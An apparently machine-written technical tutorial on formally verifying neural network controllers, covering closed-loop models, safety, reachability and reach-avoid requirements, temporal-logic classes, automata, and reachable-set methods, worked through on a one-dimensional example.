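# Verifying neural network controllers: reachability, safety and reach-avoid proofs, and why they stop short of full temporal logic

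## The closed loop and the example used throughout

A neural network controller takes measurements of a physical system's state, such as a car's speed and its distance to the car in front, and outputs a command, such as an acceleration. Engineers train these networks by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical score, or by having them imitate an existing controller. The resulting network often does well in tests but is nearly impossible to understand by inspection, because its behaviour depends on many numerical weights and on how the physical system responds to each command. Formally verifying such a controller means proving mathematically that every run allowed by the model of the system meets a stated requirement.

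Most of the proof methods address three requirements: stay out of a bad region, reach a good one, or reach the good one without first passing through the bad one. The methods differ a good deal, but they all analyze the closed loop, which is the controller and the physical system (the plant), each feeding its output to the other.

### How the network runs the plant

A digital controller acts at separate moments, not continuously. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, give a standard model of one cycle:

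1. A sensor reads the state of the plant.
2. A preprocessing step converts the reading into the network's input format.
3. The network computes its output.
4. A postprocessing step converts that output into something the actuators can deliver, for instance by limiting its size.
5. The actuators hold this input constant for one control period, while the plant moves according to its own differential equation. Then the cycle starts again.

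Control engineers call this arrangement sample-and-hold, or zero-order hold. The small conversions in steps 2 and 4 are part of the loop, so a proof that omits them does not apply to the actual controller. In a spacecraft docking problem that Wang and colleagues describe, preprocessing divides the position coordinates by 1000, doubles the velocities, and adds the current speed and speed limit as extra inputs. Postprocessing squeezes each output into the range from -1 to 1.

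The hold also means that the plant runs for a whole control period on a command the network computed for a state the plant has already left. A car travelling at 30 metres per second with a control period of 0.1 seconds covers three metres on each command. It therefore matters whether a proof covers the time between samples or only the sampling instants, and whether it models the hold at all. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 edition of a friendly competition for closed-loop verifiers. One tool, immrax, does not yet support sample-and-hold and treated every controller as if it reacted continuously, so its verdicts concern slightly different loops from those of its competitors.

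Looking only at the sampling instants makes the mathematics much simpler. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write the loop as

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(xₜ)) = g(xₜ)

where xₜ is the state at step t, π is the network, f is the plant, and g is the map from one state to the next that results from putting the two together.

### A loop small enough to check by hand

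The running example has a single number x as its state, somewhere between -4 and 4. Its plant is

x' = 1.2x + u + w

Here x' is the next state (not a derivative), u is the input from the controller, and w is a disturbance, which is zero in the simpler version of the example. With no control or disturbance, the state moves 20% farther from zero each step, so from 2 it goes to 2.4, then 2.88, then 3.456.

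The controller is a network with two hidden neurons:

u = -0.7 ReLU(x) + 0.7 ReLU(-x)

The function ReLU, the most common building block of modern networks, returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. When x is positive only the first neuron is active, and u = -0.7x. When x is negative only the second is active, and u is again -0.7x. Substituting this into the plant gives the exact closed loop:

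x' = 0.5x + w

The example network amounts to multiplication by -0.7, so it doesn't need a verifier. It is useful because the true answer is available at every point, which makes it easy to see how much precision a given method loses.

If the system starts at x₀ = 2 with no disturbance, the first neuron outputs 2 and the second outputs 0, so u = -1.4 and x₁ = 2.4 - 1.4 = 1. At the next step, u = -0.7 and x₂ = 1.2 - 0.7 = 0.5. The state continues to halve at each step.

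### Why checking the network alone is not enough

Much work verifies networks in isolation. The user gives one condition on the inputs and another on the outputs, and a tool tries to prove that every input meeting the first yields an output meeting the second. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on the annual contest for such tools, which had 13 entrants in 2026.

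In the running example, a natural property of this kind is that u lies between -1.4 and -0.7 whenever x lies between 1 and 2, so that the command always pushes the state back towards zero. The network satisfies this property, and still does if we change the plant to x' = 2x + u, because the property does not mention the plant. But the same command is too weak for the new plant. The loop becomes x' = 1.3x, and a state that starts at 2 grows to 2.6, 3.38 and beyond.

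The same gap turned up in ACAS Xu, which the field has used as a test case for years. The system issues turn advisories to unmanned aircraft so that they avoid other traffic. Its developers compressed a very large rule table into 45 neural networks, and verification researchers then began proving properties of those networks. A typical property is that the system will command a turn if an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, pointed out that such a property covers one evaluation of one network, and doesn't establish how the aircraft responds to the turn or what the next advisory will be a second later. They therefore analysed the closed loop, generously assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory, and an intruder that flies in a straight line. They still found collisions, including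 one in which the aircraft is already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system commands a turn that takes it back in.

Errors can also build up. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) note in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that a controller can be robust to small perturbations at every step and still lead the system into an unsafe state after many steps, because each command affects the states in which later commands are chosen.

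### Stating what is to be proved

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) gives one formal definition covering the few parts that a requirement on the loop needs. The wording below is simpler than the paper's.

| Term | Meaning | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | The sequence of states x₀, x₁, x₂, … that the loop produces from one start and one sequence of disturbances | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25, … |
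| Initial set, I | All allowed starting states | x in [1, 2] |
| Unsafe set, U | States to avoid | \|x\| ≥ 3 |
| Target set, T | States to reach | \|x\| ≤ 0.6 |
| Horizon, N | Number of steps the proof covers; it may be unlimited | Varies with the proof |
| Disturbance, w | An influence outside the controller's command, such as wind or sensor error | Zero, or uniform on [-0.6, 0.6] at each step |

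With these, we can write the three requirements as formulas. Each must hold for every x₀ in I and, if there is a disturbance, for every sequence of values the disturbance can take.

- **Safety:** for all t ≤ N, xₜ ∉ U.
- **Reachability:** for some t ≤ N, xₜ ∈ T.
- **Reach-avoid:** for some t ≤ N, xₜ ∈ T, and for all s ≤ t, xₛ ∉ U.

For an unlimited horizon one simply drops the bound N.

Without noise, the running example meets all three. The state halves at each step, so it never exceeds 2 and never comes near 3. After two steps it is a quarter of its starting value, so it is at most 0.5 and inside the target. Starts up to 1.2 are in the target after one step, and the rest need two, which is why the reachability formula lets t depend on the start. Requiring the same t for all starts would be a stronger condition, which holds here with t = 2 but may not hold in general.

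With noise, the loop is still safe but may never reach the target. From any state between -2 and 2, the next state is at most 0.5 × 2 + 0.6 = 1.6 in size, so no sequence of disturbances can drive the loop out of [-2, 2], let alone to 3. But if w equals 0.6 at every step, a loop that starts at 2 goes to 1.6, 1.4, 1.3, 1.25 and settles towards 1.2, without ever entering the target. Random noise will not stay at 0.6 forever, so under noise it makes sense to ask for arrival with a stated probability. Proving that takes different tools from proving something about every sequence of disturbances.

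Authors use these words differently, and the differences can change a verdict. "Reachability" often means the question of whether some trajectory can reach a given state, as it does for Wang and colleagues. As a requirement, it means that all trajectories must reach that state. "Reach-avoid" also varies. In the version above, a trajectory must avoid the unsafe set only until it reaches the target. Akinwande and colleagues require avoidance over the whole horizon, so a trajectory that enters the target at step 3 and the unsafe set at step 5 satisfies the version above but not theirs. A robot navigation problem in the competition that Sasaki and colleagues report is stricter still, because the robot must avoid an obstacle for all six seconds and be in the goal region at exactly six seconds.

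Many reasonable requirements fit none of these formulas. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, give the example of a robot that must keep visiting two offices forever. Requirements like this need a richer language, such as linear temporal logic.

### Simulation, proof, and what a verdict is worth

An easier alternative to a proof is to simulate the loop from some chosen starting states and observe the results. Industry relies heavily on simulation, and it is often the right tool for finding faults. But it cannot establish any of the three requirements, because a test campaign tries only finitely many of the infinitely many starting states in an initial set such as [1, 2].

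Even a very large number of simulations can miss a controller's failures, as Bak and Tran showed for ACAS Xu, which they already knew to be unsafe. They ran a hundred batches of 1.5 million random encounters for each of two situations. When both aircraft were at the same altitude, a batch contained 17.07 collisions on average. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and were converging, the average was 0.07, or about seven collisions in 150 million runs, so more than nine batches in ten had none. Their own method works backwards from collision states to see which starting states could lead there. Over the full range of operating conditions, it usually found a genuine counterexample in under a minute. In the converging case, the simulations never produced a collision with the aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 964.

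Verification tools usually return one of three verdicts: proved, disproved, or unknown. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines two properties that describe how far to trust these tools. A method is sound if everything it declares true is true, and complete if it declares true everything that is true. Either property is trivial to achieve without the other. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound, and one that always returns "proved" is complete. Random testing that returns "proved" whenever it finds no failure is also complete but not sound.

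A safety argument must be sound, but it mostly has to give up completeness because, as Wang and colleagues note, exact reachability is undecidable for general nonlinear systems, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. The usual compromise is to compute a set that is guaranteed to contain all reachable states, though it usually contains some unreachable ones too. If that set does not overlap the unsafe set, the loop is safe. If it does, the result is "unknown", because the loop may be unsafe or the overlap may contain only unreachable states.

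A soundness theorem applies only to a particular model of the system, and people most easily read too much into a proof when they overlook this. Bak and Tran's method rounds the state to a grid before passing it to the network, and their soundness theorem covers the loop with that rounding included. They state explicitly that a safe verdict for the rounded loop does not carry over to the original loop.

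Verifiers treat a network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds after every operation, and the result can depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. In double precision, rounding downwards, 2⁵³ + 1 - 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ - 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Szász and colleagues used such differences to build networks that behave one way in exact arithmetic and another in a particular deployment, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on them. These networks were adversarial, so they are not evidence that ordinary controllers fail in the same way. But a proof about the exact network does not cover the deployed code unless someone also accounts for rounding and the order of operations.

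Verification tools also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the contest that Ladner and colleagues report gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample, including the winner, which gave one. Even a "disproved" result needs some care, because the simulation that shows the failure is computed with rounding. The tool CORA, for example, first simulates random runs, and if one violates the requirement, it recomputes that run with guaranteed bounds before reporting a failure.

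### Loops of the kind verified today

The competition problems that Sasaki and colleagues report give an idea of current scale. In adaptive cruise control, a network with five layers of 20 neurons sets a car's acceleration every 0.1 seconds, and the task is to prove that the car keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead suddenly brakes. The quadrotor has twelve state variables and a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, which must bring the aircraft to an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 and hold it there, within a five-second horizon. In spacecraft docking, a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons fires the thrusters once a second, and for 40 seconds the spacecraft must stay under a speed limit that tightens as it approaches the craft it is docking with.

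## Working out what kind of requirement is to be proved

It helps to write the requirement down exactly and identify its kind before choosing a proof method. Some methods can only show that something bad never happens, and others only that something good happens once. Neither is enough for the robot that has to keep visiting two offices. Requirements are usually written in linear temporal logic (LTL). According to Vardi's history of the subject, *From Church and Prior to PSL* (2008), Amir Pnueli proposed LTL in 1977 for programs that run without end.

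### Writing the requirement in temporal logic

An LTL formula is a statement about one infinite run. It is built from propositions, each true or false in a given state. The running example uses two, "target" (|x| ≤ 0.6) and "unsafe" (|x| ≥ 3). The formula depends only on which propositions are true at each step, so the run 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25, … is treated as two steps where neither is true, followed by "target" at every later step.

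Formulas combine propositions with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" (written →), and with four operators that refer to time:

| Operator | True at step t if | On the run 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25, … |
|---|---|---|
| next p | p is true at step t + 1 | "next target" is false at step 0 and true at step 1 |
| always p | p is true at step t and at every later step | "always not unsafe" is true at step 0 |
| eventually p | p is true at step t or at some later step | "eventually target" is true at step 0, because x₂ = 0.5 |
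| p until q | q is true at step t or later, and p is true at every step from t up to that point | "(not unsafe) until target" is true at step 0 |

Papers usually abbreviate these to X, G, F and U. This U is unrelated to the unsafe set U. A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0.

The operators can be nested, and small differences in the nesting can change a formula's meaning. Vardi gives the example "always (request → eventually grant)", which means that every request is eventually followed by a grant. The formula "always (request → (request until grant))" is stricter because the request must also remain true until the grant. "Always eventually p" means that p is true infinitely often, while "eventually always p" means that p is true at every step from some point on.

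The noisy version of the running example satisfies only one of these requirements. From the worst starting state, x = 2, the next state is 1 + w, which is in the target if w is at most -0.4. This has probability 1/6, and the probability of reaching the target is at least as high from every other state in [-2, 2]. So with probability one, the loop visits the target infinitely often. From any x ≥ 0, a disturbance of at least 0.3 followed by one of at least 0.5 puts the state above 0.6, outside the target. This has probability 1/48, and by symmetry the same holds for negative states. So with probability one, the loop also leaves the target infinitely often and never settles there.

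The word "until" has two meanings in the literature. In the table, "p until q" requires q to happen eventually. Wolper (1983), in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive*, uses a weaker version, which also holds if p stays true forever and q never happens. Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, call the weaker version "unless". A drone that hovers in front of an obstacle forever satisfies "(not collided) unless at goal", but not "(not collided) until at goal". Reach-avoid needs the strong version, "(not unsafe) until target", provided the unsafe and target sets do not overlap.

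For a digital controller, each time step in a formula is normally a sampling instant. LTL describes infinite runs, so a run that ends has to be extended, usually by repeating its final state forever.

### What a finite run can settle

Simulations and fixed-horizon computations cover only a finite beginning of a run, called a prefix. A useful test is therefore whether a prefix could ever be enough to determine if the run meets the requirement, whatever happens afterwards.

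A prefix of a run can show that a safety requirement is violated, but not that it is satisfied. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines a requirement P as a safety requirement if every run that violates P has a prefix that no continuation can extend to a run satisfying P. For "always not unsafe", the prefix that ends at the first unsafe state meets this condition. No prefix can confirm the requirement, because the next state might be unsafe.

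A finite prefix can confirm that a run reaches the target, but can't rule it out. The prefix 2, 1, 0.5 confirms "eventually target" whatever follows, while a run that has spent a million steps outside the target could still arrive. A prefix can also confirm a reach-avoid requirement, and it refutes the requirement if it enters the unsafe set before the target. But a run that never enters either set also fails, and no prefix of that run shows the failure.

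A finite prefix of a run can neither confirm nor refute that the run visits a target infinitely often, because the run might then stay in the target forever or never return to it. Abate and Ichtchenko (2026) prove more generally that adding or removing a finite prefix never changes whether a run visits a region finitely or infinitely often. So no bounded horizon, however long, settles a recurrence requirement by itself.

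A bounded computation can still be part of such a proof. Suppose it shows that every run starting in the target set returns to it within N steps. The same result then applies from the state where the run returns, so the run keeps returning forever. In the noise-free running example N is 1, since a state of size at most 0.6 leads to one of size at most 0.3. The computation covers a single step, and induction extends the result to all later steps.

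When a requirement has a time limit, a fixed number of states is enough to decide whether it has been met. If a spacecraft's controller acts once a second, "docked within 40 seconds" is the formula "docked, or next docked, or next next docked, …", with up to 40 nexts, so the first 41 states are always enough to tell whether it holds. The same is true of keeping a safe distance for five seconds, which needs fewer states. Methods that compute reachable sets over a fixed time are well suited to these requirements.

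### Splitting a requirement into safety and liveness

Alpern and Schneider also define the opposite of safety. A liveness requirement is one for which no prefix is beyond repair: every finite run has some continuation that satisfies it. "Eventually target" is a liveness requirement, and so is "always eventually target". Reach-avoid is neither safety nor liveness, but it is the combination of one of each:

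- The safety part is "(not unsafe) unless target".
- The liveness part is "eventually target".

They prove that every requirement splits in this way. The safety part of a requirement P consists of all runs that never pass a point of no return, meaning a prefix after which P can no longer be satisfied. The liveness part consists of the runs that satisfy P, together with those that do pass a point of no return. Including the latter makes this part a liveness requirement, because every prefix then has an acceptable continuation. A run in both parts must satisfy P, because the safety part excludes every run that passes a point of no return.

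The two parts need different proofs. A safety proof typically uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. In the running example, |x| ≤ 2 is an invariant with or without noise. A proof of arrival instead uses a measure of the remaining distance and shows that it cannot keep falling forever. Without noise, |x| works as this measure because it falls by more than 0.3 at every step outside the target.

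Splitting also helps catch requirements that someone forgot to state. Manna and Pnueli describe a specification for programs that share a resource, which requires only that no two programs use it at once. A system that never lets any program use the resource satisfies this specification. Similarly, a car that never leaves its parking space satisfies a requirement to keep a safe distance.

### The six classes

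Liveness includes both reaching a target once and returning to it infinitely often, though a proof of the first may not prove the second. Manna and Pnueli therefore classify requirements more finely, again using prefixes. They take a condition that each prefix either meets or fails, such as "the latest state is in the target", and ask how many of a run's prefixes must meet it. This gives four basic classes, and combining them gives two more.

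| Class | Prefixes that must meet the condition | Standard formula |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | All | always p |
| Guarantee | At least one | eventually p |
| Obligation | A combination of safety and guarantee | one or more clauses "(always p) or (eventually q)", joined by "and" |
| Recurrence | Infinitely many | always eventually p |
| Persistence | All but finitely many | eventually always p |
| Reactivity | A combination of recurrence and persistence | one or more clauses "(always eventually p) or (eventually always q)", joined by "and" |

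In these standard formulas p and q may refer to the past as well as the present.

The classes overlap. Obligation includes all of safety and guarantee, and consists of exactly the requirements that belong to both recurrence and persistence. Reactivity includes all the other classes, and every LTL formula is equivalent to some reactivity formula. "Eventually target" asks for only one visit, but it is also a recurrence requirement because it is equivalent to "infinitely often, the run has already visited the target", which stays true after the first visit. A method that handles all recurrence requirements therefore handles guarantees too, but the reverse need not hold. It is useful to label a requirement with the smallest class that contains it.

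Negating a requirement turns safety into guarantee and recurrence into persistence, and vice versa. So a counterexample to "always eventually target" is a run that stays outside the target from some point on.

Informal wording often hides the class. Manna and Pnueli go through several things one might mean by saying that a system responds to requests:

- If there is a request at the start, a response follows at some point (guarantee).
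- If there is ever a request, at least one response follows the first one (obligation).
- A response follows every request (recurrence).
- After a request, the system eventually enters the requested condition and stays in it (persistence).
- If there are infinitely many requests, there are infinitely many responses (reactivity).

The third is a recurrence requirement because it is equivalent to requiring that the system infinitely often has no pending requests. The last one allows the system to ignore any finite number of requests, which is probably not what most people want when they ask for a responsive system.

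"Reach-avoid" also has two readings. Read as "not unsafe until target", it is a guarantee. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2024), in *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales*, class it as an obligation, which fits the stricter reading "(always not unsafe) and (eventually target)". Akinwande and colleagues use the stricter reading. If the horizon is unlimited, no finite prefix can confirm the stricter version, because the system might still become unsafe after it reaches the target, so a proof that stops at arrival is incomplete.

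The following table classifies six typical requirements, with no time limit except where one is stated.

| Requirement | Formula | Class | Can a finite run refute it? | Can a finite run confirm it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | always (distance safe) | Safety | Yes | No |
| Dock within 40 s | docked, or next docked, or … (up to 40 nexts) | Both safety and guarantee | Yes | Yes |
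| Reach the goal past an obstacle | (not in obstacle) until goal | Guarantee | Only by hitting the obstacle first | Yes |
| Patrol two sites forever | (always eventually east) and (always eventually west) | Recurrence | No | No |
| Settle and stay | eventually always settled | Persistence | No | No |
| Serve every request | always (request → eventually served) | Recurrence | No | No |

For longer formulas it is safer to let software find the class. Spot, a library for working with LTL and automata, prints it for any formula. Its documentation classifies a well-known collection of 55 specification patterns from software engineering, of which 37 are safety requirements, 12 are recurrence requirements and six belong to other classes. Control tasks may well have a different mix, but judging by these patterns, safety methods probably cover most requirements, and recurrence is probably the most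 common reason to need other methods.

*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) lists the mathematical results that support proofs of each class of requirement for systems with random noise. The proofs use supermartingales, random quantities whose expected next value is never above their present value. Safety proofs rely on results that bound how high such a quantity is likely to climb. Proofs of recurrence, persistence and reaching a target rely on convergence theorems, and reach-avoid proofs use both kinds of result. Reactivity proofs need a more general convergence theorem, due to Robbins and Siegmund.

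### How an automaton reads a run

Most methods for the higher classes do not work on the formula directly. They first translate it into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that follows the run and keeps track of whatever the requirement needs to know about the past. At each step it reads the labels of the loop's current state and moves to a new state of its own:

qₜ₊₁ = δ(qₜ, L(xₜ))

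Here qₜ is the automaton's state at step t, L(xₜ) is the set of propositions true in xₜ, and δ is the automaton's transition rule. Because the run never ends, it has no final state, so acceptance depends on which automaton states occur infinitely often.

The simplest such rule is the Büchi condition. It marks some states as accepting, and the automaton accepts a run that visits an accepting state infinitely often. Three states are enough for the patrol. The automaton waits for the label "east", then for "west", then enters a state called "round complete", from which it starts again. Only "round complete" is accepting. The robot completes infinitely many rounds if and only if it keeps returning to both sites forever.

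Vardi reports that any LTL formula of length n has a Büchi automaton with at most 2ᶜⁿ states, where c is a constant. The automaton may be nondeterministic, meaning that it sometimes has a choice of moves and accepts a run if some series of choices meets the Büchi condition. For "eventually always settled", it has to choose a moment from which it requires the system to stay settled. Nondeterminism is unavoidable here, since Manna and Pnueli show that deterministic Büchi automata can express only recurrence requirements.

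Guessing causes no problems in a system with finitely many states and no probabilities. The standard method builds the automaton for the negated formula, combines it with the system and searches the resulting graph for a cycle that is reachable from the start and passes through an accepting state. Any such cycle is a counterexample, and if there is none, the requirement holds. But in a noisy system the right guess depends on disturbances that have not happened yet, and the guesses have no probabilities. The combined system is therefore not a purely random process, so the usual supermartingale theorems do not apply.

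Abate, Giacobbe and Roy therefore use deterministic automata with a richer rule, the Streett condition. This is a list of pairs (A, B) of sets of states. For each pair, the run must visit A only finitely often or visit B infinitely often. In other words, if A keeps coming up, B must keep coming up too. Some familiar requirements look like this, with the sets described by the labels they correspond to:

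- "Always eventually p" is the pair (all states, p). No run can visit "all states" only finitely often, so p must recur.
- "Eventually always p" is the pair (not p, ∅). Nothing can visit the empty set, so "not p" must stop.
- The patrol is two pairs, (all states, east) and (all states, west).

Deterministic Streett automata can express every omega-regular requirement, which means everything that Büchi automata can express when they are allowed to guess.

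### The product of loop and automaton

To apply any of this to a controller, one runs the loop and the automaton side by side and treats them as a single system, the product. Its state is the pair (x, q), and without noise it evolves as

(xₜ₊₁, qₜ₊₁) = (g(xₜ), δ(qₜ, L(xₜ)))

The automaton has no influence on the plant or the controller.

Abate, Giacobbe and Roy work through an example that is almost the running one. The loop is again x' = 0.5x + w, but it starts at 100 and the noise lies between -0.1 and 0.1. The state must never drop below -1, and it must eventually settle between -1 and 1 for good. Their automaton has three states:

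- q₀ is the initial state, and the automaton is in it whenever the last value it read was too high.
- q₁ means that the last value was inside the band.
- q₂ means that some value was below -1, and the automaton never leaves it.

The Streett condition is the single pair ({q₀, q₂}, ∅), so an acceptable run visits q₀ only finitely often and q₂ never.

Without noise, the loop goes through 100, 50, 25, 12.5, 6.25, 3.125 and 1.5625, and the automaton stays in q₀. The next value is about 0.78, and reading it moves the automaton to q₁. At step 8 the product is at (0.39, q₁), and the automaton stays in q₁ from then on.

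A Streett condition does not depend on any finite prefix of a run, but a single drop below -1 at an early step still counts as a failure because it sends the automaton to q₂ permanently, and the product then visits q₂ infinitely often. The product thus turns every omega-regular requirement, even plain safety, into a question about which regions it visits finitely or infinitely often. Abate and Ichtchenko note that the original loop satisfies the requirement with the same probability as the product satisfies the Streett condition.

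The product contains one copy of the loop's state space for each state of the automaton, and Marzari and colleagues warn that it can be exponentially larger than the original system. A physical plant also has infinitely many states, so there is no finite graph to search for cycles. A proof must either reduce the plant to a finite model first or find suitable functions of x and q.

### A requirement that LTL cannot express

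Suppose a condition p must hold at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, but may be true or false at the odd steps. A controller might have this requirement if it uses a certain sensor only on every second cycle. The formula "p, and always (p → next not p), and always (not p → next p)" is too strict because it forces p to be false at every odd step, so it wrongly rejects a run on which p is always true.

Wolper proved that no LTL formula expresses this requirement. He considered the runs on which p is true at every step except step i, and showed that a formula with n "next" operators has the same truth value on all such runs with i greater than n. The proof is by induction on the structure of the formula. The "until" case relies on the fact that "p until q" holds now if q holds now, or if p holds now and "p until q" holds at the next step. Moving one step along such a run gives the run whose exception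 comes one step sooner, so the truth value for any larger i reduces to the truth value for i = n + 1. But the requirement is true when i is odd and false when i is even, so no formula can match it.

An automaton can easily check that p is true on every even step, by alternating between an "even" and an "odd" state and moving to a permanent failure state if p is false on an even step. LTL cannot express this requirement because it cannot count in cycles. Manna and Pnueli cite a theorem that LTL corresponds exactly to the automata that cannot count, modulo some number, how often a pattern has repeated. This limitation has mattered in industry. Vardi helped design a specification language for Intel's chip verification in the late 1990s, and recalls that the team found LTL too weak for industrial use. They extended it with regular expressions, and most of the resulting language later went into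 PSL, an international standard for specifying hardware.

A requirement that LTL cannot express is not necessarily hard to prove. For example, LTL cannot express "p at every even step", but this is a safety requirement, because a single even step without p violates it. To prove it for a neural network controller, one can add a bit called "even" to the state, flip it at every step, and prove "always (even → p)" with an ordinary safety method.

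## Computing reachable sets over a fixed time

The most direct way to prove a requirement with a time limit is to compute the set of states the closed loop can be in after each control period. Verifiers usually compute an over-approximation, a larger set that contains the exact one. Most of the effort goes into keeping the excess small, because it tends to grow from one period to the next.

### The procedure for one control period

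Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *ReachNN*, give the procedure in a form that most tools still follow. Let X₀ be the initial set. For each control period i, the verifier does the following:

1. It computes a set of commands that contains the network's output for every state in Xᵢ.
2. It carries Xᵢ through the plant's equations for one period, allowing any command from that set, and records all the states the plant can pass through on the way.
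3. It takes the states at the end of the period as Xᵢ₊₁ and starts again.

If Xᵢ contains every state the loop can be in at the start of a period, then Xᵢ₊₁ contains every state it can be in at the end. Since X₀ contains all the starting states, this holds over the whole horizon by induction. Approximations in steps 1 and 2 can therefore make the sets too large, but they never exclude a reachable state.

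The sets prove a requirement if they pass the corresponding test:

- **Safety:** no set overlaps the unsafe set, including the sets recorded between samples.
- **Reachability:** at some time, the whole set lies inside the target.
- **Reach-avoid:** at some time the whole set lies inside the target, and no set up to then overlaps the unsafe set.

Even with exact sets, a correct loop can fail the reachability test if some runs leave the target before others arrive, because there is then no single time when all of them are inside. *Closing the Loop* and similar papers compute the sets explicitly, but *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) also mentions the alternative of appending the requirement to the plant's equations as extra layers and checking whether any initial state violates it.

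### Why the sets grow

The simplest way to carry out the procedure is interval arithmetic, which replaces every quantity by a lower and an upper limit. In the noise-free running example, x starts in [1, 2]. Then 1.2x lies in [1.2, 2.4] and u lies in [-1.4, -0.7], and adding the limits gives [-0.2, 1.7] for the next state. Repeating this gives:

| Step | True set | Interval arithmetic | Width of the interval |
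|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [1, 2] | [1, 2] | 1 |
| 1 | [0.5, 1] | [-0.2, 1.7] | 1.9 |
| 2 | [0.25, 0.5] | [-1.43, 2.18] | 3.61 |
| 3 | [0.125, 0.25] | [-3.242, 3.617] | 6.859 |

At step 3 the interval overlaps the unsafe set |x| ≥ 3, although the true state is at most 0.25 by then. The intervals also never fit inside the target |x| ≤ 0.6, so neither proof succeeds.

The arithmetic is correct, but it treats x and u as independent. The upper limit of 1.7 adds 1.2x = 2.4 to u = -0.7, but the first value requires x = 2 and the second requires x = 1. Verification researchers call this dependency error. The coefficients 1.2 and 0.7 add when they should partly cancel, so the computed interval becomes 1.9 times as wide at each step, while the true width halves.

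The verifier can fix this by keeping u as a function of x. If it records that u = -0.7x on [1, 2], it can simplify 1.2x - 0.7x to 0.5x before substituting the bounds on x. It then gets [0.5, 1], [0.25, 0.5] and [0.125, 0.25], the exact reachable sets for steps 1 to 3. None of them overlaps the unsafe set, and the set at step 2 lies inside the target, so the same sets prove that the system stays safe for three steps and reaches the target.

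### Enclosing the network

On [1, 2], the example's first neuron is always active and its second is always inactive, so the network is exactly linear. The available methods differ once a neuron is unstable, meaning it can be either active or inactive. Both neurons are unstable on the wider set [-1, 2], from which the true next set is [-0.5, 1]. The table shows what several methods compute in one step from [-1, 2].

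| Enclosure | What it records about u | Next set from [-1, 2] |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Two numbers that u lies between | [-2.6, 3.1] |
| Linear bounds, simple slopes | Two linear functions of x that u lies between | [-1.2, 1] |
| Linear bounds, optimized slopes | The same | [-0.5, 1] |
| Zonotope | One linear function of x, plus independent errors | [-0.97, 1.47] |
| Star sets, exact | A separate linear function on each piece of the set | [-0.5, 1] |
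| Polynomial fit of degree 1 | A polynomial in x, plus an error bound | [-0.507, 1.007] |

Intervals are cheap and work for any activation function, but here they already overlap the unsafe set after a single step.

CROWN, the best-known method for linear bounds, encloses each unstable neuron between two straight lines. For ReLU on [-1, 2], the upper line runs from (-1, 0) to (2, 2). The lower line can be any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. A common rule picks slope 1 if the neuron's input range is mostly positive and slope 0 otherwise. CROWN then combines the lines of all neurons, working backwards from the output, into two linear functions of the network's input. With the common rule, the result is

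-0.467x - 0.467 ≤ u ≤ -0.933x + 0.467

Adding 1.2x to both sides and taking the extremes over [-1, 2] gives [-1.2, 1]. The upper end is exact, but the lower end is too low because slope 0 is a poor choice for the second neuron. With slope 1, the lower bound on the next state becomes 0.033x - 0.467, which is never below -0.5. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient descent. Any slope in the permitted range gives a valid bound, so stopping the search early may leave the bound looser but still sound.

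A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own factor between -1 and 1. In one dimension, [-1, 2] is 0.5 + 1.5a, where a is the factor. The network's output uses the same a, along with one new factor for the error at each unstable neuron:

u = -0.35 - 1.05a + 0.233b + 0.233c

When the verifier adds 1.2x = 0.6 + 1.8a, the terms in a partly cancel because the zonotope keeps the dependence between state and command. The zonotope is looser than optimized linear bounds because each neuron's upper and lower lines must have the same slope, but it is a single set that the plant calculation can use directly.

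Star sets extend zonotopes by allowing linear constraints on the factors. The tool NNV uses them, and they can be exact for ReLU networks. The verifier cuts the set where a neuron switches, here into [-1, 0] and [0, 2], and computes each piece separately. Every unstable neuron can double the number of pieces, so large networks need approximations with star sets too. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, store all the pieces in one hybrid zonotope, in which some factors can only be -1 or 1. To limit computation, they rank the unstable neurons by the area of the triangle that encloses each neuron's graph, and replace the exact description with the triangle for enough neurons to keep the number of two-valued factors within a fixed limit.

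Another approach fits a polynomial to the network and bounds the error. Sherlock, an early tool, used piecewise polynomials but handled only ReLU networks. Huang and colleagues removed this restriction with Bernstein polynomials, whose coefficients come from the network's values on a grid. In one dimension, for inputs scaled to [0, 1], the fit of degree d is

B(x) = Σ π(k/d) · C(d, k) · xᵏ(1 - x)ᵈ⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0, …, d

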